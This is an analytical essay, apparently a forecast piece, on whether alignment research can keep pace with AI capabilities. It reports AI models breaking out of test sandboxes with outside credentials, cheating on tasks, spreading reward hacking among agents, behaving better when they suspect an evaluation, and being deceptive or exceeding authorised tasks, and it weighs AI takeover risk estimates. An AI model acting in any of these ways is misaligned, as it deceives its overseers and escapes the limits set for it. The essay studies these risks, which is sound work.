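| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Judging by the two Opus models, a developer can reduce cheating considerably from one version to the next.

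Anthropic's own tests show a larger improvement. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment the model is supposed to stay inside, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The rate fell twelvefold within months, which is the kind of result people who regard alignment as ordinary engineering would expect.

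### Why a good score may mislead

A protein structure prediction that scores well in the CASP contest is just as accurate outside it, because the protein has the same shape whether or not anyone is grading the prediction. A good score on an alignment test may not carry over to real use, because a model that recognises the test may behave better during it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

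Test awareness could in principle account for the whole improvement. Suppose the new model still broke out of the sandbox 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, the measured rate would be 0.04 × 39%, or 1.6%, which is lower than the 3.1% Anthropic reported.

This is the worst case. The two percentages come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act on the thought. Leike also notes that when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the finished model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He concluded that test awareness had some effect, but a fairly small one compared with the real progress.

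That was in January, with an older model. Anthropic has since used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its risk assessment, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

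The two organisations that studied the Mythos 5 incident most closely both found that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models knowing they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). By contrast, CASP's assessors could settle their doubts about AlphaFold 2 with a protein whose structure nobody knew. Alignment researchers would need a test that a model cannot tell from real use, and such tests become harder to build as models improve.

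Tests of single agents can also miss how agents behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

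### Can AI do alignment research the way it does mathematics?

AI solved hundreds of mathematical problems in 2026 partly because computers can check proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If alignment research is mostly checkable, it could speed up as mathematics did. If it is mostly open-ended, AI may improve much faster at building capable systems than at making them safe.

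Leike puts automated alignment research as a whole on the open-ended side, among what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks". His team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising such tasks and made little progress. But he thinks researchers can divide off large parts of the work and measure them. One measure applies when a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. It is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

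(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with perfect supervision, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75 under the weak model's supervision has recovered 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap. An AI agent can try thousands of training methods and keep those that raise this percentage. Audits and automated attacks provide similar scores for other parts of the field. Leike adds that his team spends only a small fraction of its time on decisions that need research taste, so automating the rest would still help a great deal.

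Most of the difficulty may lie in a small fraction of the time, as Cotton-Barratt warned about splitting up hard problems. Someone has to judge whether a model scored well on an audit because it is aligned or because it recognised the audit, since the score can't be used to tell which. Thousands of attempts to improve an audit score will also find ways to raise it without improving the model, including by making the model better at recognising audits, whereas a proof checker in mathematics stays reliable however many attempts an AI makes.

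A related problem, raised by a commenter on Leike's essay, is that copies of one model, or a few similar models, may do most of the research and share the same blind spots. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Shared blind spots would affect small choices throughout the work, such as which results to plot or which oddities to mention, and people could not check them all. Running several unrelated models would help only if their errors differed, and they may not, because many models learn from much the same data.

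Alignment research therefore includes both kinds of problem. The engineering has quick, measurable feedback and should benefit from AI much as mathematics has. Deciding whether to trust the measurements is still an open-ended problem, and it gets harder as the models being tested become more capable.

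## Will alignment methods mature before the capabilities that need them?

Alignment research will finish in time if developers have a usable solution before AI systems become capable enough to need it. Forecasters have published many estimates of when AI systems will become that capable, but hardly any of when a solution will be ready.

### Putting a date on a solution

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety and drew everyone's forecast for AGI on a whiteboard. They then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. Very few had analysed that question before, and those who gave an answer ended up at about 2037.

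The organisers used this date to estimate the probability that alignment would come before AGI. For alignment, they assumed a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. For AGI, they used the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. They then drew a random date from each distribution many times, and alignment came first in 58.73% of the draws.

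The decimals mean nothing, since the bell curve came from a few guesses in one room. It even gave a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting took place. But the calculation is easy to repeat with a fixed date for AGI, and the result depends heavily on that date:

| AGI arrives at the start of | Chance that alignment comes first | The same, given no solution by the start of 2027 |
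|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | 3% |
| 2030 | 24% | 10% |
| 2040 | 62% | 55% |

The last column is the relevant one, because the middle column still includes the chance of a solution before 2027 and no such solution has appeared. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, only one year of the curve is left before then.

A reader objected that the original calculation treats the dates of solving alignment and reaching AGI as independent. They probably move together, because AI that is good at research would help with both problems. This correlation mainly makes whichever is expected earlier more likely to come first. Suppose the alignment date is centred on 2037 and the AGI date on 2032, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 36% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 21%, because an early alignment solution would usually be accompanied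 by an even earlier AGI.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and the company dissolved the team. The deadline was a target rather than a forecast, and the team broke up too early to show much about how hard the problem is. But any estimate of research time should allow for the sponsor losing interest, as the American government did with the fusion machine it mothballed at Livermore.

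### A base rate for alignment

Davidson's formula gives another estimate, though only an illustrative one, because nobody knows which first-trial probability suits alignment. Counting from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence brought the problem to a wide audience, there have been 12 full years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of a solution in the next five years is 5/(100 + 12 + 5 − 1), or 4.3%. The chance for 2027 alone is just under 1%.

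The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives 29% (5/17) for the same five years. The estimate is this high only because the field is young. The rule uses only the length of time a problem has gone unsolved, and 12 years is weak evidence that a problem is hard.

Counting years leaves out how much the field has grown. Stephen McAleese tried to count everyone in it and estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. If the field had grown at that rate since 2014, it would have done about 3,000 person-years of work by now.

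Nobody has a matching count for capabilities research. If 30,000 people work on it, which is a guess, there are about 50 of them for each technical safety researcher. The ratio also depends on how one classifies work that belongs in both groups, such as training a model to follow instructions.

Davidson's other way of counting treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. An ordinary research field, growing at 4.3% a year, gets through about four such trials a year, while one growing at 26% gets through 23. A first-trial probability of 1/100 per year in an ordinary field therefore becomes about 1/420 per trial, but alignment research would fit 116 trials into the next five years:

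| First-trial probability, per year in an ordinary field | Solved within five years, counting years | Solved within five years, counting researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.6% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 4.3% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 7% |

The right-hand column assumes the field keeps growing at 26% a year and that new researchers are as useful as existing ones. Even so, it seems the better column to use, given what happened to the forecast Davidson built the method for.

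### How the method did on AGI

In 2021 Davidson gave an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and only 20% by 2100. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario. Their milestone is harder in one respect, since Davidson's AGI only has to match people. For the period to the end of 2027, his formula with N = 300 gives 7/(300 + 64 + 7 − 1), or about 2%.

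One forecast can't refute another, and the AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. By August they had become too cautious. Even their most aggressive model that month gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred from new evidence in November.

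Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate.

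Davidson's 8% also looks low beside the views of people who expect slower progress. In a debate that Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who has studied how research output responds to effort, gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Erdil's estimate is more than twice Davidson's, even though it covers just over two years rather than sixteen.

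Part of the reason is that research effort is growing. A yearly chance of success based on past problems only applies if each year adds about as much work, relative to the work already done, as it did for those problems. In a field that grows by 4.3% a year, total effort doubles about every 16 years. If it doubles every year instead, the next five years contain as many doublings as about 80 years at the slower rate.

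Davidson knew this, and his estimates rose when he counted researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. With a high first-trial probability and a start date of 2000, his estimates for 2036 were 12% using calendar years, 25% using researcher-years and 28% using computing power. Even 28% by 2036 is below the range that the AI Futures Project gives for 2027. The rest of the gap must come from evidence about what AI systems can already do. Davidson deliberately excluded that evidence because he was asking what someone should believe after spending the years since 1956 in isolation, with only annual figures on effort and computing power.

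The same thing could happen to alignment. If AI agents did useful alignment research, total effort might grow a hundredfold in five years, which would take about 300,000 person-years of work. Davidson's formula then gives a chance of 49%, 40% or 23% for the three first-trial probabilities in the table. AI companies could probably pay for that much work. It is much less clear that work by AI agents would contribute as much as the same amount of work by people. The best evidence on this comes from capabilities research.

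### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

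The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the strongest part of the case, but METR's staff could see it and had little reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

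Anthropic's public account in August had been more cautious, saying that AI was speeding up its research but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the document's private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

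A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026) makes roughly this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total.
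2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, speed grows with the square root of labour (λ = 0.5 in Jones's formula), so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, though. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Cotra acknowledges that her factor of ten also depends on the split she assumes between labour and computing power.

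Lifland and colleagues extended such trends to the point where a company would rather have AIs alone do its research than the best human team working without AI. A straight line through recent progress reaches that point by the end of 2027. An exponential curve through the staff's own reports reaches it in mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, reaches it in February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all draw on about a year of data from one company.

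METR's tests of public models also show fast progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would grow tenfold in a year and reach 2,000 hours, one person's working year, in a little under two years, around the autumn of 2028.

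Just doubling the effort spent on alignment so far would take about 3,000 such person-years. If 27-hour horizons applied to alignment research, companies could buy those person-years in large numbers. But the 27-hour figure is for tasks with answers that a computer can check.

### Will alignment research speed up as much?

Suppose that at the old pace a usable alignment solution is four years away and dangerous capabilities are five years away. If AI then speeds up both kinds of research fivefold, alignment still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from a year to about ten weeks. Testing the solution, persuading other companies to adopt it and writing rules may take six months even with AI's help, in which case the solution would arrive too late. So an equal speed-up is bad for alignment if alignment has more steps that AI can't shorten than capabilities research does.

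The argument for expecting AI agents to speed up alignment and capabilities research equally is that much of the work is the same. Researchers in both fields write code, train models, run experiments and analyse the results, and an agent that does this well for one team can do it for another.

Some direct evidence suggests a smaller effect on alignment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which is a routine part of safety research. Its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are open-ended, so it is hard to train models on them with reinforcement learning, which works by rewarding success.

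These are only two kinds of task, and newer models may do better. Still, if AI systems can't yet produce a useful test for a field, it will be hard to use 100,000 AI researchers in it. Capabilities research needs judgement too, for example in choosing a direction, but a company can usually find out within weeks whether its choice improved the benchmark scores.

Companies also decide what their agents work on. If they assign agents as they seem to assign staff, with dozens on capabilities for each one on safety, alignment will get more help than before but no larger share. Developers have to be able to trust the agents too, especially with alignment. An unreliable agent working on algorithms wastes computing power, but one working on alignment can make an unsafe model look safe. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers,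 and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

Other considerations suggest that alignment could gain more:

- **Less need for experiments:** If some alignment research is mostly thinking, with λ close to 1, ten times the labour makes it ten times faster. With λ at 0.5, as Cotra assumes for algorithms, the same labour makes capabilities research only about three times faster.
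- **A small starting point:** Doubling the total effort on alignment takes about 3,000 person-years. If capabilities research has used 50 times as much, doubling it takes 150,000.
- **Faster work in sequence:** Cotra compares AI's help to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. That differs from hiring ten times as many people, because it also shortens steps that have to follow one another. The 25-year sequence in Soares's example would take two and a half years.

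The first and third of these only help if AI is good at conceptual work that nobody can quickly check, and METR's results suggest that it isn't yet. Over the next year or two, the measurable parts of alignment will most likely keep up with capabilities, or nearly so, while the open-ended part falls behind. Whether the open-ended part catches up later depends on how much time there is after that.

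### Christiano's warning and the slower view

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks there may be very little time. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military.

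Without a slowdown, Christiano also sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover within the year, given that superintelligence arrives in that time.

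He expects that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders for their work will help for the next few generations of models, though he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one works would be 78%. But their failures probably aren't independent, because one fact about how models learn could make several approaches fail at once. Developers would also have to recognise which one had worked. Christiano hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. That would require alignment research to speed up at least as much as capabilities research in the months when people are least able to check the work.

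Christiano's warning deserves weight because he has worked on the methods for a decade and was more hopeful about them than some of his critics. But his one-in-three estimate is one person's judgement, and there are no similar events to base it on.

People who expect slower effects point out that METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear answers, and that progress on these may carry over poorly to the rest of the economy. Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors, who described the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes observers who see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, largely shares Christiano's fears but puts the chance that AI will be able to fully take over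 AI research in 2027 below 50%, and warns against treating that year as the baseline.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If it arrives then, the bell curve from 2022 gives alignment a 55% chance of coming first, compared with 3% if AGI arrives at the start of 2028. A forecaster who gives the two dates equal weight gets 29%, which is far from the chance under either date. Yet Erdil's practical conclusions are close to those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. The two agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

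### What a slowdown would change

Several of the people who expect fast progress want to delay it. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano makes a narrower proposal, that companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft and until alignment has improved. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

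If only years are counted, an extra year from a pause adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a solution, given a first-trial probability of 1/100. But a pause would also free people and computers. If 3,000 of the assumed 30,000 capabilities researchers moved to alignment, the field's total effort to date would double in about ten months. Counted in researcher-years, that doubling gives a 4% to 12% chance of a solution, depending on the first-trial probability. The newcomers would need training, so the gain would be smaller at first. Existing AI models would remain available during a pause of Christiano's kind and could help with whatever alignment work they do well.

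If early research is often misdirected, as Toby Ord argues, a year's pause later would be more useful than one now, because researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. But a late pause is riskier, because companies might not notice the last point at which they can stop until they have passed it. Christiano also fears that if China steals a superintelligent model midway, the leading companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Because of the same rivalry, Erdil and Kokotajlo conclude that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.

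So far, the delays have been short and voluntary. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's first results.

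The delay therefore set OpenAI back a month or two. That may have been long enough to fix faults that tests can detect, but it was far too short for the open-ended part of the problem. A company can also keep using a shelved model internally, where METR found the acceleration. To give alignment more time, a slowdown would have to cover the models that companies use for their own research, and outsiders can't currently see most of the evidence on how fast those models are improving.
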